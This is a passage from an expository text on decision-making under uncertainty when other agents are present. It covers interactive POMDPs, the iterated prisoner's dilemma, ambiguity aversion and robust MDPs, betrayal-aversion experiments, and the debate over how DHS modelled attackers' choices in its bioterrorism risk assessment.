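Now a second agent plays at the same doors with the same rewards. Its actions don't directly affect the first agent's reward, but whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side for the next turn, so earlier growls no longer help locate it. Each agent also hears a creak from the left, a creak from the right, or silence, and 90% of the time this matches what the other agent did.

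Meeting the tiger carries a large penalty, but it is not a dead end because play continues. The puzzle therefore does not directly try Little and Thiébaux's test. It concerns an earlier step, whether the planner can include the other agent in T at all.

### The second agent as noise

In the noise version, the planner's model has no second agent. On each turn, each door opens with probability 0.1, and nothing happens with probability 0.8. These figures come from the puzzle's last turn, when an agent opens the left-hand door if its p is below 0.1 and the right-hand door if its p is above 0.9. If the planner knows nothing about the other agent's belief and treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, each door has a 0.1 probability of being opened.

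Noise makes growls less informative. The calculation below is not in the paper. Between two growls, the tiger has a 0.2 chance of moving to a random side, and so a 0.1 chance of switching sides. A belief of 0.85 falls to 0.78 before the second growl, which then raises it to about 0.95 instead of 0.97. Opening the door is now worth about 4.8.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi instead propose the interactive POMDP, in which the planner's belief covers both the tiger's position and the other agent's state of mind. They compared it with the noise version for games of one, two and three turns, assuming the planner knows everything about the other agent except its belief. The table gives predictions in the order open left, listen, open right.

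| Length of game | Prediction in the noise version | Prediction with an explicit model | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 turn | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | The same | Identical |
| 2 turns | Unchanged | Allows for how many turns the other agent has left | Higher with the explicit model |
| 3 turns | Unchanged | Also tracks what the other agent has probably heard; 0.009, 0.966, 0.025 on the second turn, after a growl from the left and no creak | Higher by a wider margin |

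With one turn, the other agent's action doesn't matter to the planner, because it can affect only later turns. With two, the planner gains by knowing that an agent with another turn left behaves differently from one on its last turn. With three, it also gains from its own evidence about the other agent's belief. If the planner hears a growl from the left, the other agent probably heard one too. That agent will almost certainly listen again, but if it opens a door, it is more likely to open the right-hand one. Given that prediction, a second growl from the left makes opening the right-hand door worth about 6.4 to the planner, close to the 6.7 it is worth to an agent playing alone.

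Each value is what a planner expects under its own model, so part of the gap may arise because the noise planner underestimates its reward, not because it makes worse decisions. The policies are better evidence because they show what each planner does. Suppose a planner is fairly sure where the tiger is, listens, and hears a creak. If it has an explicit model of the other agent, it infers that the tiger has probably moved and that the other agent, having just lost its own information, will not open a door for two turns. The noise planner cannot make this inference. With the explicit model, two growls from the same side are then enough for the planner to open the opposite door, even if it originally believed the tiger was there.

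### Beliefs about beliefs

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build the explicit model in levels. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the tiger and treats everyone else as noise, so the noise version is level 0. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the tiger and about level-0 agents, a level-2 agent also considers level-1 agents, and so on. The models can also include agents that aren't rational, such as a simple machine or an agent that picks every action with equal probability.

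Updating such a belief takes two steps. Suppose the planner has no idea where the tiger is and knows the other agent doesn't either. In the prediction step, the planner solves the other agent's problem and finds that it will listen. The other agent will then put the probability of "tiger on the left" at either 0.85 or 0.15, depending on the growl it hears. The planner assigns 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 to the tiger being on the left and the other agent thinking so, and 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 to the tiger being on the right and the other agent thinking it is on the left.

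In the correction step, the planner uses its own observation. After a growl from the left and no creak, it multiplies the probabilities of the cases with the tiger on the left by 0.85 and the rest by 0.15, then rescales them to add up to 1. The probabilities of the two cases above become 0.7225 and 0.0225. The planner is now 85% sure that the tiger is on the left and 74.5% sure that the other agent also leans towards the left.

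This restores most of what the test needs. The other agent's behavior may change from turn to turn, but the planner can predict the change because the state includes the other agent's belief, which causes it. The computation grows quickly, however. With at most M models at each level, a planner at level l has to solve on the order of M^l POMDPs, which are already much harder to solve than MDPs. A planner at any finite level may also mispredict an opponent who reasons at a higher one. Adding levels forever doesn't solve this, because infinitely nested beliefs are computable only in the limit. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also point to impossibility results, similar to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, for agents that model each other.

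### A partner who copies the last move

The tiger agents affect each other only by accident. Modelling the other agent as a fixed probability can be more harmful when that agent responds to the planner. Au and colleagues use the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. A well-known policy, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

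Suppose a planner has played about 100 rounds against a partner who plays tit for tat. The planner has defected in one round out of ten, so the partner has cooperated 90% of the time. If the planner treats this as a fixed probability, it expects 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 a round from defecting and 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from cooperating, so it keeps defecting. If it cooperated in the previous round, it gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round. Over ten rounds it earns 14, while steady cooperation would have earned 30.

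Updating the estimate of how often the partner cooperates does not help. If the partner cooperates with a fixed probability q, defecting is worth 1 + 4q and cooperating is worth 3q, so defecting looks better at every q. As the partner's cooperation rate falls, the planner sees a partner who has turned hostile and has no reason to stop defecting.

The planner's mistake is to treat the partner's probability of cooperating as independent of the planner's own previous move. In the same record, the partner always cooperated after the planner cooperated and always defected after the planner defected. Once the previous move is part of the state, the game is an ordinary MDP again. Au and colleagues do this with an imperfect version of tit for tat that copies the last move 90% of the time. Against this partner, always cooperating earns 2.7 a round in the long run, alternating earns 2.45, and always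 defecting earns 1.4.

The choice of states can also hide a dead end. Suppose the partner forgives a defection with probability 0.1 and otherwise never cooperates again, and the planner's goal requires the partner's help later. Defection then has a 90% chance of leading to an avoidable dead end, but the goal remains possible after either move, as the third condition requires. A model with one fixed cooperation rate has no state for "partner lost for good", so anyone who applied the test to that model would wrongly conclude that the problem was not probabilistically interesting.

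Au and colleagues describe DBS, a program that learns such conditional probabilities as it plays. It estimates how likely the other player is to cooperate after each of the four possible pairs of moves, giving more weight to recent rounds. It then plans 60 rounds ahead, makes one move, and plans again. They entered it in a tournament where each move had a 10% chance of being reversed. These reversals can trap two tit-for-tat players in long runs of retaliation, so when a normally consistent player does something unexpected, DBS waits to see whether the change lasts.

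Nine of the 165 entrants were versions of DBS, and seven of those finished third to ninth. The two programs above them each had a team of other entrants designed to give it points. This is good evidence that a short memory and constant relearning can work with many kinds of partner, though it comes from a game with only two moves and rules that make no mistake irreversible.

### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

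DBS takes its probabilities from observation. A 1982 exchange in *Management Science* debated whether a player needs anything more. *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (Kadane and Larkey, 1982) applied to games the subjective view of probability, on which a probability expresses a person's degree of belief. On this view, a player should form probabilities for the other players' moves and choose whatever has the highest expected utility. As the philosopher Isaac Levi summarizes their position in *Prediction, deliberation, and correlated equilibrium* (1997), whether the other players are rational is an empirical question, no principle of rationality obliges a player to believe that they are, and sensible players may end up outside any equilibrium. Spohn's *How to Make Sense of Game Theory* likewise treats other people as part of the outside world, "though certainly rather complicated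 and often very dear ones".

The game theorist John Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982) that this throws away information. If players are rational and expect each other to be, there are limits on what each can reasonably believe about the others. Harsanyi added that even when players do not expect full rationality, game theory can help them form sensible expectations.

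Aumann (1987) tried to reconcile the two views in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*. He criticized Kadane and Larkey for ignoring that a rational player must consider how others reason about that player. Suppose it is common knowledge that all players maximize expected utility and that their probabilities differ only because they have different information. Aumann proved that their choices then form a correlated equilibrium, in which players may respond to related signals, such as a coin toss they all see.

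The condition about information, called the common prior assumption, matters a great deal. In Aumann's example of what can happen without it, one player wins 9 from the other if their choices match and loses 9 if they differ. The full game also gives each player a safer option, which neither takes. The first player thinks a match has probability 2/3, and the second thinks a mismatch does. Each expects to gain 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 9 = 3, although whatever one wins the other must lose. Both are maximizing expected utility, but at least one must be wrong about the odds.

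Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, reached a similar result without assuming a common prior. They considered an outside observer who offers bets based on the players' choices, and proved that an outcome gives the observer no riskless profit from the group exactly when it has positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. But this argument will only persuade players who mind losing money as a group, and two opponents have no obvious reason to.

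For planning, the evidence favors Kadane and Larkey when the counterparty has habits. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy of choosing each move with probability 1/3 breaks even on average against any opponent. Au and colleagues report that in international competitions between programs, some that predicted their opponents did much better. Harsanyi's and Aumann's objection is stronger when the counterparty is studying the planner. The planner may then reasonably expect the opponent to anticipate any predictable choice, but T(s′ | s, a) cannot represent that belief.

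Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi borrow from both sides. They follow Kadane and Larkey in predicting first and then choosing a best response, and they object to relying on equilibria because a game may have several and an equilibrium doesn't specify what to do once somebody departs from it. But they make most of their predictions by solving the other agent's decision problem, which assumes that the agent is rational. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) describes a similar compromise in risk analysis, where a similar dispute arose over terrorism. The analyst assigns subjective probabilities to the opponent's aims and resources, then solves the opponent's problem to get probabilities for the opponent's actions.

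### When the other agent is learning too

A planner rarely knows a counterparty's policy in advance. Zhu and Lin show how it can plan when the policy is unknown but fixed. The planner starts with a list of possible policies, called types, and a probability for each. After every observed action, it multiplies each type's probability by how likely that type was to take that action, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The type is a hidden part of the state, so the problem is a POMDP. An exact solution accounts for some moves revealing more about the others, but is feasible only for small problems. An alternative that needs less computation is to treat the current belief as permanent, solve the resulting MDP, take one step, update the belief and solve again.

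The planner can learn by observation only about situations that have come up. A planner that has always cooperated has no data on how its partner responds to defection. To find out, it would have to defect, and with an unforgiving partner, doing so could lead to a dead end.

A more basic difficulty arises when the counterparty also learns. Zhu and Lin assume that the other agents ignore history and do not adapt, which they call "a strong assumption". In an invented example based on state F in the five-state problem, the planner succeeds if its sign differs from the opponent's. The planner counts the opponent's past signs and plays the opposite of the more frequent one, or plus if they are tied. The opponent knows this rule, keeps the same count, and always plays the sign the planner is about to play, so the planner fails every time. The opponent's signs alternate, starting with plus.

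The planner never succeeds, even though its record now shows an opponent who plays each sign half the time, which suggests a 50% chance of success on every move. It could notice the alternation and exploit it, but an opponent who adapts can block the new rule too. If the planner chose by a private coin toss, it would still succeed half the time. More data helps the planner only if the opponent's policy stays the same for long enough, or changes by a rule that the planner's model includes. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi mention convergence results from game theory which suggest that players who learn about each other can get close to optimal play, but leave open whether these results apply to their framework.

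Zhu and Lin tested 13 planners in grid worlds with up to 50 agents, each trying to reach its own goal without collisions. Their planners modeled every other agent as taking a shortest path to an unknown square, with occasional random moves. In some tests this was roughly true. In others, the opponents sometimes chased the planner, or every agent ran the same planner and so was modeling all the others. Planners that carried out an equilibrium, a set of collision-free paths for everyone, were never the best, since the other agents had no reason to follow their part of it.

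One of the simplest designs, the "safe agent", did well in most cases. It rules out any move that could cause a collision, then takes the remaining move that brings it closest to its goal. To do this, it needs only a list of what the other agents can do, without any probabilities. However, it can wait forever behind an agent that has stopped on its only shortest path. Zhu and Lin's improved version treats an agent that has stood still for long enough as an obstacle and plans a route around it.

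## The stranded climber and a helper of unknown reliability

Like the safe agent in Zhu and Lin's grid worlds, the stranded climber could manage without probabilities, but only because the bystanders were certain to help. Suppose instead that the street is empty except for one stranger. The climber can still go down the wall alone, which works with probability 0.6. The alternative is to ask the stranger to put the ladder back and hold it. If the ladder slips, the fall is fatal. This second descent works with probability q, and the climber knows only that q lies between 0.5 and 0.9. (This variant and the calculations based on it are invented.)

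The choice is hard only because the stranger's failure is irreversible. If an unreliable stranger walked away, the climber could ask first and go down the wall if no help came. The chance of survival would then be q + (1 − q) × 0.6, which is at least 0.8, and asking would be right for every q.

With the slipping ladder, the two risks are

P(dead end | climb alone) = 0.4 and P(dead end | ask) = 1 − q.

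Asking is safer if q is above 0.6, and going alone is safer if q is below 0.6. The goal remains possible after either action, so the problem meets the third condition of Little and Thiébaux unless q is exactly 0.6, where the two risks are equal. The climber can therefore be almost certain that the problem is probabilistically interesting without having any idea which plan is safer. Rough estimates were enough to choose between the bare wall and the drainpipe, but here the safer plan changes within the range for q. If the range ran from 0.65 to 0.9, the climber could choose to ask without further information.

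To choose, the climber has to turn the range into a single number, and there are several ways of doing so.

| Rule | Value of climbing alone | Value of asking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the worst case | 0.6 | 0.5 | Climb alone |
| Take the midpoint | 0.6 | 0.7 | Ask |
| Put weight w on the worst case and 1 − w on the best | 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.4w | Ask if w is below 0.75 |

Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, compare rules of these kinds, usually called the maximin criterion, the principle of insufficient reason and the Hurwicz criterion. The principle of insufficient reason treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favor any of them. If all values of q are equally likely, their average is the midpoint, 0.7. But the climber could equally well think in terms of the odds, q/(1 − q), which run from 1 to 9. If all odds in that range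 are equally likely, the average q is about 0.8. Asking is the better choice on either figure, but if the wall were safe three times out of four, it would be better only on the second.

### Urns with unknown contents

Economists call the climber's situation ambiguity, meaning that the probabilities are unknown. The standard example is from Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws one ball, and a bet pays $100 if the ball has a winning color.

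| Winning colors | Possible probability of winning | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities explains both choices, because the first implies that black has a probability below 1/3 and the second implies that it has a probability above 1/3. Ellsberg argued that nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, but that the behavior is "deliberate and orderly" and follows a rule that one can write down.

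Both choices do follow from maximizing the worst case, as the last column of the table shows. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave this rule a foundation in 1989. If C is a set of probability distributions, u measures how good an outcome is, and f is an option such as a bet, then

value of f = min over p in C of the expected value of u(f) under p,

and the person picks the option with the highest value.

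Their argument starts from a person's preferences and works back to the set C. Standard expected utility theory requires that a person who prefers one bet to another still prefer it when a coin toss decides whether each bet is replaced by the same third bet. Ellsberg's urn shows why people may violate this. A person who tosses a coin to decide between betting on black and betting on yellow wins with probability 1/3, whatever the urn contains, so the toss removes the ambiguity. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep the requirement only when the third bet pays the same for every color, since such a bet cannot hedge against anything. They also assume uncertainty aversion, meaning that hedging between two equally good bets never makes a person worse off. Together with more familiar conditions, these assumptions imply that the person chooses as if by the formula above.

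The theorem supports the cautious climber less than it may seem to, because C comes from the person's preferences, not from the evidence. A climber who hears that q is between 0.5 and 0.9, but acts as if it were between 0.65 and 0.75, satisfies all the axioms and asks for help. So the theorem does not require anyone to decide by the lowest value consistent with the evidence. Strong caution is also not universal in practice. In Binmore and colleagues' experiment with Ellsberg's bets, ambiguity aversion appeared only as a secondary phenomenon.

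### Planning for the worst distribution

Planning researchers make a similar distinction between chance and ignorance. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) give the example of a self-driving car in *Decision-making under uncertainty*. The speed the car reaches varies by chance each time it accelerates with the same force. But if the engineers know only that its mass is between 950 and 1,050 kg, they are uncertain because they lack a measurement. They have no logical reason to assign a probability to each possible mass unless they know something about how likely it is. An ordinary MDP describes only the uncertainty due to chance. Badings and colleagues warn that the probabilities in an MDP are often estimated from data, and that small errors in them can lead to a poor policy.

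A robust MDP replaces each probability distribution with an uncertainty set, which contains all the distributions the planner considers possible. In the simplest sets, each outcome's probability lies in an interval, but the planner can't always assume the worst end of every interval, because the probabilities must add up to 1. In an example from Badings and colleagues, an action leads to a good state with probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and to another state with probability between 0.2 and 0.4. The lowest possible probability of reaching the good state is 0.6, because the probability of reaching the other state is at most 0.4.

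The planner then looks for the policy with the best worst-case result. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, works with rewards to maximize instead of costs to minimize, and gives the equation

v(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · v(s′) ].

Here v(s) is the value of state s, P(s, a) is the uncertainty set for action a in state s, r is the reward, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This is Bellman's equation with one extra step, in which the planner finds the distribution in the set that gives each action its lowest expected value. The planner then chooses the action with the highest worst-case value. For the climber, with a reward of 1 for reaching the ground and no discounting because the problem is so short, the equation gives max(0.6, 0.5) = 0.6, so the climber goes alone.

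The equation uses the worst distribution for each state and action separately. This is valid if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that any possible distribution for one state and action can occur together with any possible distribution for another. The set is called rectangular because if x can lie anywhere between two limits, and y can lie anywhere between two others whatever the value of x, the possible pairs (x, y) fill a rectangle.

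Human helpers can easily violate this assumption. Suppose there are two strangers in the street, and the climber knows that one succeeds with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.5, but not which is which. The equation evaluates each stranger separately and assigns each 0.5, so the climber goes down the wall, where the chance of survival is 0.6. But only one of the strangers can be the less reliable one. If the climber tosses a coin to choose between them, the chance of survival is 0.7, whichever of them is more reliable.

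Grand-Clément describes a weaker form, s-rectangularity, that handles this case. It lets the worst distributions for different actions in the same state depend on each other, while keeping different states separate. The planner then chooses the probability π(a) of each action before the worst case applies:

v(s) = max over π of min over P(s) of Σ π(a) · p(s′ | a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · v(s′) ],

where P(s) contains the possible combinations of distributions for all the actions in s, and the sum runs over a and s′. Random choices can help here, as they did against the opponent in the five-state problem. When each action has its own separate set, some policy that never randomizes is optimal.

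Even under s-rectangularity, a planner can combine outcomes that could never occur together. Suppose the climber has to come down in two stages, with one of the two strangers waiting at each. Whichever stranger is reliable, the chance of surviving both stages is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A planner that assumes the worst case at each stage separately gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a bare wall offered a 40% chance of survival, this planner would wrongly choose the wall.

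Researchers still accept rectangularity because the alternatives are much harder to compute. With an arbitrary uncertainty set, even finding the worst case for a single policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known and most researchers doubt that one exists. The best policy may also depend on everything that has happened so far. Grand-Clément proves that rectangularity by state is essentially the weakest assumption under which an equation of this kind gives the right answer for all rewards, starting points and discount factors.

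### The cost of caution

Critics of worst-case planning object that it bases the whole decision on one extreme possibility. In the climber's case, going alone instead of asking raises the probability of survival by at most 0.1, if q is 0.5, but lowers it by 0.3 if q is 0.9. Oddly, a worst-case planner may also put no value on information. Suppose the climber could learn q before choosing, for example by watching the stranger handle the ladder. If all values of q are equally likely, a climber who then picks the safer option survives with probability 0.7125, compared with 0.6 for one who always goes alone. But the worst case is 0.6 with or without the information, so a climber who looks only at the worst case would give up nothing to get it.

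The seriousness of the outcome does not answer this objection. Both options fail in the same way, with a fatal fall, so being cautious means choosing the one with the smaller risk of death, and the climber doesn't know which one that is.

A better defense is that the planner can base the size of the uncertainty set on evidence. Suppose the climber's range comes from a record of 20 similar rescues, 14 of them successful. The usual approximate 95% interval for q is then about 0.5 to 0.9. If the record showed 70 successes in 100 rescues, the interval would be about 0.61 to 0.79, and even a worst-case planner would ask. Grand-Clément notes that if the set has at least a 95% chance of containing the true probabilities, the robust policy has at least a 95% chance of doing at least as well as its worst-case value. The planner gives up some average performance for a guarantee it can state in advance.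 That guarantee is more useful to a hospital or an airline, which may have to justify its policy to others, than to a person on a roof.

The uncertainty set should also reflect only the planner's ignorance, not ordinary variation among strangers. Suppose strangers in this town succeed 70% of the time on average, with individuals ranging from 50% to 90%, and the climber gets one at random. The climber's chance of survival is then 70%. Grand-Clément proves more generally that if new transition probabilities are drawn independently at every step and the planner doesn't see them, only their average matters. A planner that built its uncertainty set from the spread among individuals would guard against a risk that the average already includes.

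Linking the uncertain quantities, as in the example of the two strangers, can also reduce excessive caution, but not always. In one popular model, a few shared factors determine all the transition probabilities, with known weights. Grand-Clément shows that if rewards do not depend on the next state, each policy that depends only on the current state has the same worst-case value in this model as in one with a separate set for every action, so the shared factors do not make the model less pessimistic about these policies. This is because the worst value of each factor is then equally bad wherever it appears.

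Learning from experience can also help. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, a planner repeatedly chooses between the same two actions. One action always leads to a good state and the other always to a bad one, but the planner does not know which. If it ignores the past, it can do no better in the worst case than toss a coin every time. If it tosses a coin once and remembers the result, it reaches the good state on every later occasion. With a discount factor of 0.9, its guaranteed return rises from about 2.4 to about 4.3. The advantage disappears if the uncertainty set also includes all the intermediate probabilities, because in the worst case both actions then work half the time and there is nothing useful to learn.

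Even after these replies, the evidence does not settle the original climber's choice. Still, for a climber with no record to consult and no guarantee to give, asking for help looks better than going alone. Asking is worse only if q falls in the lowest quarter of the range, and the loss is then small. Going alone would be reasonable for someone with a particular reason to suspect this stranger, but that suspicion is evidence about q and should change the range.

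### A game against nature

The minimum in the robust equation has the same effect as an opponent who picks the worst distribution after each of the planner's moves. Grand-Clément makes this exact by turning the robust MDP into a two-player game. In state s, the planner chooses an action a, leading to an intermediate position (s, a). The second player, often called nature, then chooses a distribution from P(s, a), and chance draws the next state from it. The planner receives the reward and nature loses the same amount, so the game is zero-sum. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) describes the uncertainty set as the adversary's set of actions. Grand-Clément traces the observation to the first paper on robust MDPs, by Satia and Lave (1973).

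The form of rectangularity determines the order of moves. If each action has its own set, nature moves after seeing the planner's action, like the player in the snowball fight who can see each throw coming. With s-rectangularity, nature and the planner move at the same time, which is why random choices can help only in that case.

The game also shows that a robust MDP drops the assumption that the probabilities are known, and relaxes the assumptions that they stay fixed and don't depend on the planner's policy. *Beyond discounted returns* reports that, for discounted rewards and convex s-rectangular sets, an adversary gains nothing by changing the probabilities in response to what has happened. The planner's guarantee therefore holds even if the stranger is careful on Monday and careless on Tuesday, or is careless only with climbers who often need rescuing, as long as q stays within the range.

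However, the game does not describe the stranger accurately. It assumes the stranger gains from every fall, which is too pessimistic, because most strangers would prefer the climber to survive. But it is too optimistic about a stranger who wants the climber dead, because that stranger could pull the ladder away and reduce q to zero. The uncertainty set stops at 0.5 because it is based on what ordinary helpers do, and there is little reason to expect a murderer to stay within that range.

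A more serious problem is that hostile nature cannot respond to incentives. Suppose the stranger can hold the ladder carefully, which makes q equal to 0.9, or carelessly, which makes it 0.5. The effort of taking care lowers the stranger's payoff by 1 unit, and the stranger values the climber's safe arrival at b units. Care raises the chance of a safe arrival by 0.4, so the stranger takes care if 0.4b exceeds 1, which means b exceeds 2.5. A stranger with b = 5 takes care without a reward. One with b = 2 does not, but will if the climber promises a reward worth 1 unit for a safe arrival, which raises b to 3. The robust model sets q to 0.5 regardless of what the climber promises, so a planner using it would have no reason to offer a reward.

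To use this opportunity, the climber needs to know something about what the stranger wants. Estimating b may be no easier than estimating q, but with an estimate of b the climber can predict how q would change if the climber acted differently. A single figure for q is not enough for that, even if it comes from good data. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) makes the related point that treating other agents as part of the environment is correct only while their behavior stays fixed. Robust planning allows their behavior to vary within limits but still leaves out the reasons for it.

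### Choosing between a person and an urn

A robust planner treats a careless stranger and a loose rung alike if they have the same range of probabilities, but people do not always do so. In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) tested whether people accept the same gamble as readily when another person decides the outcome as when a random device does. In their trust game, the first player could take $10 for certain or leave the outcome to a second player. If trusted, the second player chose between $15 each and a split of $8 for the first player and $22 for the second.

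The experimenters asked the first players for the lowest probability of a trustworthy partner at which they would take the gamble. If the share of trustworthy partners in the session reached that minimum, the player took the gamble, and otherwise the player got the $10. Asking only whether players trusted their partner would have mixed their feelings about the gamble with their guesses about the odds.

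The matched lottery had the same payoffs for both people, but a draw from an urn replaced the second player's decision. A third version was a plain lottery with no second person. In all, 145 people in the Boston area took part, each in only one version. In the trust game, 9 of the 31 second players chose the equal split, so the experimenters set the probability of the good outcome in both lotteries at 0.29.

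| Version | What decides the outcome | First players | Mean minimum | Median | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lottery | Urn | 25 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Matched lottery | Urn, with payoffs for a second person | 29 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Trust game | The second person | 31 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

A player interested only in the average payoff should accept any probability above (10 − 8)/(15 − 8), or about 0.29. The typical answers in the two lotteries were close to that, while the trust game's were much higher. Dislike of the unequal payoffs alone can't explain the difference, because the matched lottery had the same payoffs. Bohnet and Zeckhauser concluded that people suffer an additional loss when somebody betrays them. For a player otherwise indifferent to risk, the trust game's average answer of 0.54 makes sense if receiving $8 through betrayal feels roughly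 like receiving $4.

A later study, *Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008), added 688 students from Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey to the original American participants and scaled the payoffs to local wages for student research assistants. Across the six countries, people again demanded better odds from a person than from an urn. The difference was statistically significant in four of the countries taken separately and larger in Oman than in the rest of the sample. Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal* puts the difference at 10 to 20 percentage points in the United States, Switzerland and Brazil.

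Ambiguity is a rival explanation, because players in the trust game might have felt less sure of the odds. Bohnet and colleagues reply that this should not affect the answers. A player who names a minimum of 0.4 is in effect committing to gamble if the probability turns out to be 0.4 or more and to take the $10 otherwise. The best minimum does not depend on how likely each probability is, or on whether the player has any idea how likely it is.

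This reasoning is sound for players who understood their answer as a cutoff. Everyone took a quiz on the procedure, but a player could pass it and still consider the odds when naming a number. Some may have given a higher figure because they were unsure what strangers would do. The two groups also had slightly different information. Players in the trust game knew that the probability came from other participants' choices, while those in the lotteries knew only that the experimenters had fixed it beforehand. The experiments therefore give good evidence that people treat human and random sources of risk differently, and somewhat weaker evidence that betrayal is the whole reason.

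Even if betrayal fully explains the result, the result concerns how much people dislike a bad outcome, not how likely that outcome is. The experimenters matched the probability of the good outcome in the person and urn versions. The results give no reason to think that people are harder to predict than urns, or that a planner should use a different method for them.

In an MDP, a dislike of betrayal belongs in the costs or rewards, not in the transition probabilities. Suppose the climber knows that q is 0.7, and counts survival as 1, death from an unaided fall as 0, and death through the stranger's carelessness as −k. Asking for help is then worth 0.7 − 0.3k, which is less than the 0.6 for climbing alone only if k is greater than 1/3. A climber who dislikes betrayal that much may reasonably prefer to climb alone, but is accepting a 40% risk of death instead of a 30% risk to avoid a particular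 way of dying. Little and Thiébaux's test uses the chance of reaching the goal, and by that measure asking is still better.

A planner that lowered q to 0.5 to reflect the same feelings would make the same choice here, but it would underestimate how often rescues succeed. If a second stranger with a known success rate of 0.6 were also available, the planner would choose that stranger over the better helper, even though the climber would feel equally betrayed by either.

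## Terrorism risk: event probabilities or an attacker who chooses

Unlike the stranger with the ladder, who had no reason to care what the climber thought of the odds, terrorists have good reason to find out what a government expects of them, because they can then do something else. American risk analysts argued for years about whether probabilities can still describe such an opponent's decisions, starting with a government assessment of bioterrorism.

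### Probabilities for an opponent's decisions

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a computer model that ranked 28 biological threats by how many deaths each could be expected to cause. DHS had asked the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, to review the method. One chapter of the resulting 2008 report, *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, explains how the model worked.

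DHS used probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers had developed for accidents at nuclear reactors. Its main tool is the event tree. The tree starts from a single event, which branches into its possible outcomes, and each outcome leads to another event that branches in turn. A complete path through the tree is a scenario. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the outcomes along the path, then

P(scenario) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

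The expected loss is the sum, over all scenarios, of each scenario's probability times its consequences.

The DHS tree had 17 stages. At 12 of them, the outcome was a decision by the attackers, such as what kind of target to choose. The other five concerned whether the authorities would detect or stop the attackers. Experts supplied probabilities for the outcomes at every stage, as they might for a valve that sometimes sticks. They gave ranges to show how unsure they were, and the program drew 500 sets of probabilities from these ranges. But the ranges only expressed doubt about fixed probabilities and didn't make those probabilities change when the defenses did.

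In planning terms, the tree had no actions, because even the government's decisions had probabilities. It resembles an MDP in which everyone's policy is already fixed. An analyst could compare two defenses only by changing some of the numbers and solving the tree again, and the attackers' probabilities would not change unless the experts revised them too.

### The National Research Council's objection

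In the review's example, scientists discover that one of the threats is far more or far less deadly than they had believed. The model's estimate of the consequences would change, but its estimate of how likely attackers were to choose that threat would not. The National Research Council concluded that, for decisions this complex, the probabilities of attackers' choices should be "the outputs of analysis, not required input parameters". It added that fixed probabilities are unsuitable when attackers can watch what the government does and react.

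A later chapter, the National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, offers three replacements. The simplest keeps the tree but lets the attacker take whichever branch has the highest expected damage. Another uses game theory, solving the game many times with randomly varied payoffs and counting how often each decision is best. The third is an optimization in three stages:

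min over d, max over a, min over m of [ damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a, m) ].

The government first chooses its defenses d, and the attacker sees them and chooses an attack a. The government then responds with measures m that its earlier investments made possible. The middle maximum, taken over a, replaces the experts' probabilities. The council advised DHS not to base decisions on its assessment until DHS had corrected this and other faults.

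Five members of the review committee, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), also object in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* that multiplying many small probabilities makes a grave threat look insignificant. A small probability for each scenario is not a fault in itself, because any scenario described in enough detail is improbable and the tree adds up all of them.

The more serious problem is how the experts spread the probability among the attacker's options. Suppose an attack on one of ten targets would cause a loss of 100, and an attack on any of the others a loss of 10. Experts who think all ten equally likely will expect a loss of 19. An attacker who knows the figures and wants to do the most damage will choose the first target and cause a loss of 100. An average can't exceed its largest value, so assigning probabilities to this attacker's choices can never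 overstate the loss and will usually understate it. Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk* quotes Gregory Parnell, who chaired the committee, as saying that later research found the same risk of underestimation, and that the ranking of threats could also change.

### The case for asking the experts

In its reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) denied that the model ignored the fact that attackers are intelligent. It argued that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had first considered what terrorists want and how they decide. It also concluded that using such probabilities as inputs was at worst open to scientific debate, based on a technical note by Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt about the opinions of leading risk analysts.

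Ezell, von Winterfeldt and three co-authors set out the principle behind this in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They defended the formula

risk = P(attack) × P(success | attack) × consequences.

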